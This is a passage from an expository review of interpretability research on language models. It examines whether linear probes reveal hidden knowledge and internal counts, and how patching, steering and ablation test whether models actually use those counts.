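An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score has a clearly higher K than every external one. In practice, the researchers compared one linear probe with three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the output "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct.

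One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma's answer probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, its judgement of whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

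Across about 1,700 questions and three models, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one.

This probe only has to choose among candidate answers, and someone who cannot recall who makes the Volvo B58 may still pick the right company from six names. In the counting experiment, Ait Hou and colleagues' probe had no candidate answers and had to produce the number from the activations. However, a model can work out the length of a list from the text it is given, whereas a question about the B58 does not reveal the manufacturer.

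### Is the knowledge really hidden?

Three papers from 2026 challenge parts of this account. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output scores. They gave a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe scored a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. When the conclusions were ranked instead by the model's own score for "YES" minus its score for "NO", the valid one came out higher 89% of the time.

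The model's scores therefore separated valid arguments from invalid ones fairly well, but its score for "YES" was always higher than its score for "NO". Counting the answer as "YES" only when its score was higher by a fixed margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores nearly disappeared (98.9% against 98.0%).

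This is a good reason to compare probes with output scores as well as with answers, but a misplaced threshold cannot explain the results on facts. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, and adding a fixed amount to every score doesn't change their order. A single threshold would not fix the counting errors either. On a list of eleven, after writing "1", Qwen 32B gave the wrong digit "2" a probability of 89% and the correct digit "1" 11%, so the right answer is visible in the output as the second most likely. But raising the score for "11" by a fixed amount would create errors on lists of twelve.

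Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ask in *Masked by Consensus* whether such probes reveal anything specific to the model. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that read a different model's activations often did about as well as probes that read the model's own, presumably because the models tend to get the same questions wrong. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes that read the model's own activations did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

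A probe can detect that a question is difficult without having any information about the answer. This weakens claims based on predicting success, but not Orgad and colleagues' results on choosing between answers to the same question, because the difficulty is the same for every candidate answer. It matters even less for counting, where the aim is only to find out whether the model that answered "12" had the correct count in its activations. Another model that reads the same list may well have the same count, but that doesn't affect the conclusion about this one.

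In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion without probes, so they could test closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and treated a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. By this test, the strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But when these models answered ordinary questions without reasoning first, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly.

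Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions, two of which test the fact in reverse. The definitions less easily explain the recovery through reasoning, because the model had to pass the same four questions with and without reasoning, and reasoning helped much less with facts that had failed the encoding test. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model can state only in some contexts. Qwen's trouble with lists of eleven fits that description, since the model gives the right number once it has written out the items.

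## What a probe result does not show, and how to check it

The probes recovered the correct count from models that answered wrongly, but they had an advantage over those models because researchers had trained them on hundreds of lists labelled with the correct totals. A probe may succeed because of what it learned from those lists, or because the lists contain some other clue that rises with the count. It may also miss information that is in the model. Researchers can check for all three problems, but some of the checks were designed for grammar and suit counting less well.

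### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could do well by recognising the word and recalling its usual tag. To measure how easily a probe memorises, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might be a preposition wherever it appeared. Nothing that ELMo had learned about grammar could help with this control task. They then defined

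selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any set of tags.

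Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on an untrained network that received the same word vectors as ELMo.

| Source of the activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: accuracy | Hidden-layer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

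A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained network. Comparing their selectivity shows that the probe on the untrained network depended more on recognising words. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe's accuracy depends on how much the probe itself can learn, as well as on the representation it is given. A less powerful probe can therefore be more informative. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

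*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a model's activations cannot contain the answers to a control task. A random tag depends only on which word it belongs to, which activations do encode. The paper's own probe predicted 74.5% of the random tags correctly, which would make it unselective, although another test in the paper had suggested it was selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers an alternative that accounts for the probe's complexity by estimating how many bits it would take to send the tags to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags needs a long message even if it is accurate.

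For counting, the larger difficulty is that the count is a property of the whole list. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Ait Hou and colleagues instead shuffled the counts among their lists, and their probes then performed at chance. This helps rule out a leak between the training and test data, such as the same list appearing in both. It rules out little else, because even a powerful probe cannot predict a randomly assigned count for a list it has not seen.

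*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* argues that its letter-counting probes need no control task, because no word or token used to train a probe appeared in its test. This largely addresses the worry about memorising, but not completely. If "strawberry" is in the training data and "strawberries" is in the test, their activations may be similar enough for the probe to reuse a memorised count. A probe could also beat chance by estimating word length, because longer words tend to contain more repeated letters.

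Khoshnoodi and Bargal point out that a linear probe has no more capacity than the model's own output head. However, they trained their probe on clips labeled with the correct counts, while the output head learned to predict text of every kind. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model had learned to use the count.

### When the count is also the length

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how many times "apple" appears in a list containing only that word. Llama-3.2-1B answered "8" for ten apples. Venkatesh then trained probes to predict the count from the model's activations for lists of 3 to 15 apples. From the first layer onwards, their R² was above 0.99, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Venkatesh concluded that the model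 represents the count correctly but fails to output it.

Venkatesh checked that every word was a single token, to rule out errors caused by tokenization. But as a result, a list of ten apples is exactly one token longer than a list of nine. A probe that recovered the length of the text, or the position of its last token, would get the same near-perfect score without any information about how many apples there are.

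A network can provide such a clue without counting. Suppose that a prompt contains n apples and 30 other tokens, and that attention at the last position averages the vectors from all positions. The share of the average that comes from apples is n/(n + 30), which rises from 9% for three apples to 33% for fifteen, and a probe could learn to convert that share into n. An untrained network might do something close to this, so it would be a better comparison than the one Venkatesh reports, which uses the vectors that enter the first layer. Attention has not yet acted on those vectors, so the one at the last position is the same for every list and no probe could recover n from it.

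Probes for lists of one repeated word also had smaller errors than probes for lists of different words (0.09 to 0.25 items, compared with 0.29 to 0.52, in the layers where they differed most). Venkatesh infers that the model encodes the count more precisely in the condition where it answers wrongly. But when every word is "apple", the lists differ only in length, so the length should also be easier to recover.

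A probe could be highly selective for the wrong property. If it recovered only length, it would do very well on Venkatesh's real counts and fail on shuffled ones. High selectivity therefore would not establish that the activations encode the counts, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says it indicates that activations genuinely encode the property in question.

A better control shuffles labels only among examples that share the suspected clue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes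 still did better than their controls. A counting experiment could similarly shuffle counts among texts of equal length. In Venkatesh's lists, however, each length goes with only one count, so shuffling would leave the labels unchanged and the experiment cannot separate count from length.

The simplest way to separate the number of apples from the length of the list is to add distractors, so that a ten-word list may contain three, six or nine apples. Venkatesh gave the models lists with a few distractors, but did not train probes on them. Qwen2.5-3B, which counted ten apples correctly, also answered "10" when one of the ten words, in the middle of the list, was "banana", as it would if it were reporting the length of the list. But it gave a different number when the banana was at some later positions, or when there were two bananas, so length alone does not explain its answers. Dai and Fan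 trained probes on mixed rows of this kind.

Another method is to vary the number of tokens per item. In examples from Ait Hou and colleagues, a list of eleven common words takes 11 tokens, eleven rare words take 31, and eleven random strings take 49. A probe that had learned to count tokens on common words should predict far more than eleven for the strings. If it still predicts eleven, token count is an unlikely explanation. If the probe fails on the strings, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may encode the number of words and the number of strings differently. Even for common words, the direction that tracked list lengths up to ten did not track the lengths of longer lists.

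### When a probe finds nothing

Low probe accuracy does not show that a model fails to encode the information, although early papers on probing often took it that way, as Belinkov notes. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for a digit from a question in the activations at the last token of the prompt. A standard probe, tested on new questions, recovered the digit only 12% to 27% of the time, when guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The paper then compared ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, so any difference in the activations had to come from the digit. This method recovered it 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models. The digit was there, but differences between questions had obscured it from the standard probe. On bare additions, where only the numbers vary, a standard probe recovered both numbers at least 96% of the time.

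The form of the probe matters too. A ridge probe assumes that counts lie in order along one direction. Suppose instead that a model places the counts 1, 2, 3 and 4 around a circle, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The best linear regression (without a penalty on the weights) is

predicted count = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂

which gives 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. It cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. A linear classifier with a separate score for each number gets all four right, for example by scoring each number by how far the activation points towards its place on the circle.

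*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found a difference of this kind in models that take both images and text. A probe that predicted the count as a single number was unreliable, especially in later layers. On the same activations, linear classifiers, circular probes and probes with hidden layers all scored above 80% on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

A probe can also produce a false negative if it is applied at the wrong token position. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, probes for letter counts in Qwen2.5-3B were more than 90% accurate on individual tokens in the early layers, but stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt. Attention can retrieve information from earlier positions, so a count that is missing at one position may be available at another.

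A convincing negative result needs probes at every layer and at several positions, including nonlinear probes. If the nonlinear probes succeed, selectivity becomes more important. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks that track a changing state. Where a linear probe did badly, a probe with a hidden layer did no better (in one comparison, 52.5% against the linear probe's 56.0%), which makes it less likely that the linear probe had missed something.

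When a probe finds nothing, the most important check is a positive control, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on the same amount of data to find something of similar difficulty that they know is there. If the control probe cannot find a digit copied straight from the question, the original probe's failure to find a total is almost no evidence that the total is absent.

### A small model and three failed logins

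In a 2026 experiment, researchers checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept a count without being asked to. The model read about 4,000 artificial sessions on a login page. Users could read at any time but could write only after logging in. Three failed attempts locked the account permanently, and logging out reset the number of failures to zero. A session was always in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, or "rule broken", which was also permanent. The text never named the current state, and the third failure produced the same error message as the first two.

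After each event, a linear classifier predicted the state from the model's activations. It was right 88.6% of the time on sessions it had not seen in training. Always guessing the most common state would have been right 20% of the time, and a classifier that used only the text reached 76.9%. The text baseline is much more informative because it shows that most of the probe's success could have come from the words in the transcript.

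The researchers also tested the probe on cases where the order of events changed the final state. For example, logging in and then out leaves a user logged out, while the reverse order does not. No method that ignores order could exceed 60.4% on these cases. The probe reached 80.8%, so the activations must carry information about the order of events as well as which events occurred. Probes on an untrained version of the model did much worse.

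As a control task, the researchers trained probes on random labels that depended only on how the events were phrased. They found that the high scores in early layers came partly from memorised phrasing, so they used layer 18 for their main results, although layer 4 had the highest accuracy.

The probe identified "logged in" and "zero failures" about 96% of the time, but "two failures" only 70% of the time, mostly confusing it with "locked". When the researchers made the probe choose between those two states in cases where order mattered, it was right 50.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. No layer gave meaningfully better results. In a second set of sessions, which stated the rules at the start, the probe was right 56% of the time. The researchers concluded that the model does not store the distinction.

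This test requires more than counting to three. Compare these two sessions:

- fail, log in, log out, fail, fail
- log in, log out, fail, fail, fail

Both examples contain three failures, but the first ends with two failures since the reset and the second ends with a locked account. If the model counted every failure correctly but ignored the reset, its activations would encode the number three in both cases, and the probe would perform at chance. The result is therefore evidence that the model does not keep a count of failures since the last reset, and weaker evidence that it keeps no count at all.

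The probe's errors also changed as the sessions went on. Its accuracy on "two failures" was 82% immediately after a failed attempt, but fell to 34% after two to four turns of irrelevant text and to 10% after five to eight. Accuracy on "locked" rose from 59% to as much as 96%. The researchers took this to mean that the model becomes more certain that the account is locked.

The drift may instead come from the probe. A locked account allows little except reading, because another login attempt would break the rules, whereas a user with two failures can try again. Long uneventful stretches may therefore be more common in locked sessions. Suppose each turn is uneventful 90% of the time when the account is locked and 60% of the time after two failures. Five uneventful turns in a row then multiply the odds of "locked" over "two failures" by about 7.6. A probe could learn this pattern from its training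 data and drift towards "locked" even if the model had no information about the number of failures.

The early figures also suggest that the distinction is sometimes present. Immediately after a failed attempt, the probe chose "two failures" in 82% of sessions where that was right, but in at most 41% of locked sessions. A probe with no relevant information would choose it equally often in both kinds of session. These figures include sessions where order does not matter, so the difference may come from the total number of failures or from another clue in the text.

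### Do two probes make the same mistake?

When a probe wrongly predicts "locked", the model may have encoded the wrong state, or the activations may contain nothing useful and the prediction may be arbitrary. The researchers tried to separate these cases with a split-half test. They divided the training sessions into two halves, trained a new probe on each, and compared the two on cases that the original probe had got wrong. If the model had encoded a definite but wrong state, both new probes should find it. The two probes agreed only 34% of the time, although the original probe's confidence in these errors had been 79% to 93%. The highest agreement for any pair of states was 62%.

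This check is easy to run and useful, especially against treating a confident probe as evidence of what a model has encoded. But 34% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two probes that choose evenly at random among six states agree about 17% of the time, while two that choose at random between only two states agree at least half the time. A useful baseline would be how often the new probes agreed on cases the original probe got right. Each new probe also had only half the training data, which could make a weak but real signal look like noise.

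The result is also hard to reconcile with the drift. If the probe's output reliably drifts towards "locked" after several uneventful turns, probes trained on each half of the data should drift the same way and make many of the same errors.

High agreement would not have shown that the model had encoded the wrong state, either. Two probes trained on separate halves of Venkatesh's lists would probably agree closely, and both might be recovering length. A split-half test measures whether a probe's predictions are reproducible, which they can be even when they depend on a confound such as length.

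The login experiment is better controlled than many that report successful probes. It includes text-only baselines, an untrained network, a control task and a search across layers, and the probe's success on other states is a partial positive control. The result is fairly good evidence that this model does not keep a linearly readable count of failures since the last reset. The model could still encode the count nonlinearly, or compute it only when needed by using attention over the failed attempts, which remain in the text.

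In Venkatesh's experiment, a closely related model, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, correctly counted repeated words up to eight when asked. Counting adjacent repeated words is easier than tracking scattered failures and resets, but the result makes a general inability to count to three less likely. The researchers planned to test whether the model would attempt a forbidden action when the probe gave the wrong state, but never did. Without that test or an intervention on the activations, we don't know how the probe's errors relate to the model's behavior.

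### What a model contains and what it uses

Belinkov distinguishes information that a probe can extract from information that the model uses for its own task. Even a perfect probe does not show that the model uses the information, because researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and this training does not test whether later layers depend on what the probe finds. Belinkov describes work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on examples that all had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to recover the property.

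Elazar and colleagues tested use more directly by removing information. If a linear probe has weights w, they can remove what it finds from an activation vector x by calculating

x′ = x − ((w · x)/‖w‖²) w

After one direction is removed, a new probe may still find the same information along another, so researchers repeatedly trained a probe and removed the direction it found. High probe accuracy did not necessarily mean that removing the information would greatly harm the model's predictions. *Refit the Probe* also argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information.

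Models do sometimes use the information a probe decodes. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a model's activations using a probe for whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model then did better on sentences that tested subject-verb agreement. So a model may or may not use a property that a probe can decode, and the probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does.

Ait Hou and colleagues make the same reservation about their own results, noting that a count can be readable without lying along the directions that the output head uses. When Qwen 32B answers "12" for a list of eleven, the probe can read eleven from its activations, but that count clearly does not determine the answer. On lists of ten, which the model gets right, the readable count might determine the answer or might play no part, and the probe would be equally accurate either way.

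## Changing the internal count to see whether the answer follows

A probe reads a model's internal activations without changing them, so it can detect a count that has no effect on the answer. To test whether the model uses the count, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes to match.

### Turning a five into a seven

Suppose a model answers "5" for a list of five plums and "7" for a list of seven, and researchers suspect that certain activations encode the count.

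In patching, researchers run the model on the list of seven and save some of its activations. They then run it on the list of five, replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "7", the saved activations were enough to produce that answer. As a control, they also copy activations from a different list of five, such as five pears. If that changes the answer too, patching may just be disrupting the model.

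A successful patch can still be uninformative. Copying the whole vector at the last position after the last layer will always produce "7", even in a model that has memorised its answers, because the output head receives only that vector. A patch in the middle of the network is more informative, but if it fails, the model may have retrieved the count from positions that the researchers did not patch.

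Researchers can also patch only part of a vector. If v is a direction of length one, x is the vector from the list of five and s is the vector from the list of seven, the patched vector is

x′ = x + (v · s − v · x) v

This gives x the same value as s along v and leaves the rest of x unchanged.

To steer the model, researchers average the activations over many lists of seven, subtract the average over many lists of five, and add the difference to the activations for a new list of five. If this works, the model should answer "7", and a random vector of the same magnitude should not have that effect. Researchers should also add the difference to the activations for a list of three. If it represents two more items, the model should answer "5", whereas a vector that only makes "7" a more likely answer would produce "7" again. If steering has no effect, the direction may be wrong, or the researchers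 may have applied it at the wrong layer or too weakly.

In ablation, researchers remove the suspected count, for example by replacing it with its average over lists of many lengths. If the model can no longer answer "5", it probably needed what they removed. But almost any damage can cause wrong answers, so researchers should check that removing a random part of the same size does less harm, and that the model can still do related tasks such as copying a number. If the model still answers "5", it may not use that count, or it may have another copy of it.

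### Edits at the last position

Dai and Fan used all three methods on six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The models read rows of identical items, mostly short enough for them to count correctly. Linear probes at the last prompt position recovered the count well at each of four depths (R² of at least 0.94 on counts left out of training).

The researchers then changed the value that the probe reads, without changing the rest of the vector. The answer almost never changed, although the edits were large. In one model, moving the count by 20 items shifted the last-layer vector by 57% of the distance between the vectors for two real counts.

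Copying the whole last-layer vector from another row always transferred the first token of that row's answer. Copying everything except the value along the probe's direction worked equally well, but copying that value alone never worked. The direction accounts for only 3% to 9% of the squared difference between two such vectors, so leaving it out barely changes the patch.

At this depth, the answer depends mainly on the directions that the output head uses to score number tokens. Copying only these directions transferred the answer every time in five of the six models. Ablating them left at most 6 of 20 answers intact in any model, while ablating the probe's direction left all 20 intact. But the results were much the same when the models copied a number from the prompt or looked one up in a short list. These directions therefore carry numeric answers in general, and we expect changing them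 to change the answer whether or not the model had counted.

Dai and Fan also gradually blended the vector for one count into the vector for another. The answer usually jumped from one number to the other about halfway through the blend. Of the 79 pairs with a possible answer in between, only one passed through a number more than two away from both ends. By the end of the network, the models seem to select between answer tokens rather than track a quantity.

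In the early layers, even copying the whole vector at the last position rarely transferred the answer. The model could still retrieve the count from the items, so the failure of the probe's direction in those layers is weak evidence that the direction was wrong.

### Shifting the whole row

Dai and Fan therefore edited the activations at the items themselves. For a shift of three, they gave the 10th item the values typical of the 13th, the 11th those of the 14th, and so on to the end of the row. They tried shifts of up to eight in either direction and measured how far the answer moved per item of shift. A value of 1 means the answer moved by the full shift, and 0 means it did not move.

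| Model | Layer | Count shifted at the items | Random shift at the items | Count shifted only at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 of 24 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
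| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the two gpt-oss models and Gemma, the answer moved by a fifth to a half of the shift. The evidence is weaker for gpt-oss-20b at layer 17, where a random shift also had a sizeable effect. The other three models barely responded at any of the four depths. They may use the count at a layer the researchers did not test, or get it by a route the edit did not affect. Shifts at the earliest depth had no effect in any model, presumably because later layers recomputed the count from the tokens.

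The edit also changed more than the count. The edited directions contained 64% to 99.9% of the variation between items, and identical items differ only in their position in the row. The edit therefore makes each item look as if it came earlier or later in the text. The three models that responded must use the edited information, but that could be a tally of the items or just their position.

### Transplanting a running count

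Another experiment tested whether a model would continue counting from a total copied from another row. Suppose one row has 20 items and another has 30. The researchers would replace the activations at the last few items of the shorter row with those from the end of the longer row, add three new items, and ask for the total. The shorter row would then contain 23 items, but a model that continued from the copied count would answer "33".

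In gpt-oss-20b, replacing the last eight items' activations from layer 8 upwards with those from a donor row produced the predicted total in 10 of 13 new cases, and the total was within one of the prediction in 12. Writing back the row's own activations, or using a donor with the same count, changed nothing. Activations from an earlier part of the donor row made the model continue from the lower count at that point. This is stronger evidence than transferring a finished answer, because the model had to combine the transplanted count with items that neither row had contained.

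Gemma needed twelve items instead of eight and gave the predicted total in 9 of 20 cases, while gpt-oss-120b gave it in 7 of 18. Gemma's total matched the prediction whenever the transplanted count was no higher than the row's own count, and was off by one or more when it was higher. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing only the last one, two or four items had no effect, so the running count does not depend on the last item alone.

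The same edit affected a task without counting. Gemma read histories in which named objects swapped places, and the researchers transplanted activations from a history with a different first swap. Gemma then gave the location from that other history in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit that changed nothing. It still correctly reported which locations were named in the first swap. When Gemma could reason before answering, it went back over the history and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 cases. So these activations seem to hold a running summary of what has happened, which may be a count or something else.

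### Count, length and the capacity limit

To separate count from length, Dai and Fan trained probes on rows that mixed the target item with others. The probes' directions for the number of target items and for total length were about 65 to 89 degrees apart, so the activations carry some information about the count that is not just length. But this information was imprecise, and the probes gave the exact count in only 19% to 29% of trials. In three of the six models, the probes were still exact more often than the model's own answers.

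Probes trained on uniform rows did not work on mixed ones. The probes may have detected row length rather than count, or the models may encode counts differently when there are distractors. The counting interventions all used uniform rows, so it is still unknown whether changing the internal count of target items in a mixed row would change the answer.

Once a row exceeded a model's counting capacity, shifting the items moved the answer by at most 0.1 per item. Dai and Fan also applied probes trained on shorter rows to these longer ones. At the earliest depth, the predicted count rose by 0.3 to 0.5 per added item in five models, but by only 0.06 in the sixth. At the last layer, it fell in all six models as the row grew. Dai and Fan conclude that early layers keep a weakened signal of the row's size, which later layers no longer turn into an exact answer.

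The probes may partly explain the reversal. Ait Hou and colleagues' probe for short lists also failed on longer lists, although other probes could tell those lists apart. Training new probes on rows beyond the capacity limit would show whether the models lose the count there or only encode it differently.

### A tally that updates from item to item

*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) studied much shorter lists, mostly of one to nine fruits, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its method, CountScope, copies an item's activations into a short prompt containing a placeholder item and a question about how many there are. The model then has to produce a number from the copied activations. Unlike a probe, CountScope needs no training.

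The activations of the third "apple" in a row of apples made Qwen2.5 answer "3". For each of the nine items in such a row, the model gave the item's position a probability of at least 84%. In lists of different fruits, the probability was almost 100% for the first three items but fell to 69% for the fourth and 12% for the ninth. The version of Qwen that takes images showed a similar but weaker pattern, with probabilities between 34% and 76% for images of up to five shapes.

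To test whether the model uses this tally, the researchers copied the last items of one list over the first items of another. Suppose they copy the last two of seven apples over the first two of five. Three apples remain in the second list, so a model that continues counting from seven will answer "10". They scored the result by averaging the rise in the probability of the predicted answer and the fall in the probability of the original one. Qwen2.5 scored 0.90 with two copied items when the question came before the list.

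When the question came after the list, the score was only 0.16, although the model was about 92% accurate on rows of one fruit in either order. The model may keep a running tally when the question comes first and find the total in another way when it comes last. Hasani and colleagues describe the counter as memoryless, meaning that each update depends only on the latest count. But copying a single item scored only 0.23, and gpt-oss-20b needed eight items on its longer rows, so the latest count seems to be spread over several tokens.

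The researchers also replaced only the last item. When they put the last of seven apples into a list of five, Qwen2.5 tended to answer "7". When they put the last of five apples into a list of seven, it tended towards "6", although this effect was weaker (a score of 0.25 against 0.54). The model seems to report the highest tally in the list, and the sixth apple still had its own. A researcher who had predicted "5" would have recorded a null result, even though the model was using the tallies.

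Steering also worked. Subtracting the average activations of third items from those of sixth items gives a vector that should move an item three places along. Adding such vectors shifted Qwen2.5's answer towards the intended number, with scores between 0.60 and 0.85 for shifts of one to four places. When Hasani and colleagues computed the vectors from lists of fruit and applied them to lists of animals, the model gave the intended number 68% of the time on average. The model therefore represents differences in count similarly for fruit and animals, as we would expect from the abstraction principle. But the counts were not fully general, because the count for one kind of fruit often restarted after a long interruption by another kind.

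Much of the count can also be read from the commas. In lists of different fruits, CountScope recovered the count more reliably from the commas than from the fruits. When the researchers replaced every comma's activations with those of the first comma, the probability of the correct answer fell by 0.75 in rows of one fruit and by 0.97 in lists of different fruits. A list has exactly one fewer comma than items, so a model that counts commas is still counting, although the researchers call the commas a shortcut.

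With the commas removed from the text, Qwen2.5 was right 97% to 100% of the time on rows of one fruit, while Llama 3 was right only 19% to 25% of the time. So although changing the commas' activations badly disrupted Qwen2.5, it must have another way to count when there are no commas.

### Why a readable direction may have no effect

As the comma experiment suggests, a model may have more than one source for the same answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing a feature in one place may have no effect because the model also represents it elsewhere. They cite McGrath and colleagues, who found that some normally inactive components take over when researchers disable others.

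A direction can also be good for reading a count but poor for changing it. Suppose the first number in an activation vector is the count plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves the count. But going from five items to seven changes only the first number. If later layers use only that number, a push of length 2 along it raises the count by 2. A push of the same length along the probe's direction raises it by only about 1.4 and lowers the second number by the same amount, which may disturb something else.

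Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared a range of directions, from one adjusted for noise, like this probe, to the plain difference between averages. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the plain difference, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well.

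Something similar may have happened in Dai and Fan's last-layer experiment. Their probe's direction had no effect there, but 8 to 32 directions taken from the average activations for each count had at least 90% of the effect of copying the whole vector.

Patching along a direction can also cause the opposite error, by changing the answer even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs its input, x. Its three internal units have values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is not connected to the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the number to the output.

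Patching from an input of 7 into an input of 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the units from (5, 0, 5) to (6, 1, 5). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 5 = 7. The patch measures the difference between the inputs at the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and adds part of it to the second unit, which is normally zero. This produces the output for an input of 7 without changing the third unit, the only one the network ordinarily uses.

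They found a similar effect in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". Patching one direction inside an MLP block reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the block's output, the preference fell by only 14%, and patching all of the block's internal activations slightly strengthened it. They also found a direction in the residual stream that reversed the preference, and it still did so after a similar check. They recommend patching the residual stream and testing any direction in other ways.

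Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how a network distributes information. The MLP patch changed GPT-2's actual choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They agree that the residual stream carries the information.

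They also argue that the check would reject the third unit in the tiny network, which does carry the number. Removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output leaves a fifth of the effect, so the patch gives 5.4 instead of 7. This happens only if the shortened direction is left at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, the patch gives 7 again, but so does a patch along the misleading direction when we shorten and rescale that too. The check therefore does not distinguish the two in this network, with or without rescaling.

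A pathway that works only after a patch is weak evidence about how the model normally gets its answer. The counting transplants are less likely to have this problem because they replaced whole residual-stream vectors instead of searching for a direction that changed the answer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also patches the residual stream, but looks for parts of it that vary almost independently, so that exchanging one part is less likely to create a combination the model would never produce.

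### From a working tally to a concept

The null results are weak evidence that a concept is missing. Muse Glimmer, Qwen3.6 and Llama 3.3 barely responded when Dai and Fan shifted the items, but all three count short rows correctly, so something inside them must determine the total. A null result would be stronger evidence if researchers had tested whole vectors at many layers and positions, and if the same edit worked in a model known to keep a tally. Even then, it would mainly show that the model does not use that particular tally.

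The positive results show more than probes do because they meet Harding's requirement that a model use the information in its activations. They also partly address the objection that an altered model is a new system, because the transplanted counts came from the model's own activations on another row and the edit did not teach it how to add the new items.

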